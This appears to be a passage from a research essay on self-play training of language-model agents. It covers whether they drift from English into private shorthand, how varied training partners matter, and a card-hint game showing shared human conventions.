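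The first explanation fits the results best. Scores with people stopped rising or fell within ten rounds, and did so sooner when the model began with more skill. The training method may also have helped prevent a private shorthand. It only made the model imitate dialogues it had already produced, which were initially in ordinary English. A shorthand would have had to appear by chance and earn an above-average reward before training could reinforce it. Many more rounds would give this more chances to happen.

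The idea that one model can stand in for a population is less convincing. A model may be able to imitate many speakers, but in self-play it will mostly speak in its usual way unless something makes it vary. Training on its own best dialogues narrows the range further, and in the semi-competitive game the model's vocabulary shrank. In the experiments with user simulators, asking one model to adopt different personas also added little. If a pretrained model can imitate a population, training has to elicit that variety deliberately.

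Pretraining supplies many conventions that people share. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game in which a hinter shows one of its own cards to indicate a target card in the guesser's hand. Sometimes the best hint resembles the target, and sometimes it works only by elimination, because the hinter has no similar card. In three of the four kinds of round, all the models always gave the hint that people would be expected to give. In the hardest kind, they did so 94% of the time. The models had no training on the game. The habits they have in common are an advantage here because people share them.

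Starting from a pretrained model doesn't ensure that an agent keeps using English once training on reward begins. To test whether varied partners help, a developer could train one copy of a competent model by self-play until it gets worse at working with people. Other copies could train for equally long, some with a frozen pool of separate runs of the same model and others with a frozen pool of models from different companies. If people found the agents from both pools equally easy to work with, separate runs of one model would be independent enough to serve as varied partners.
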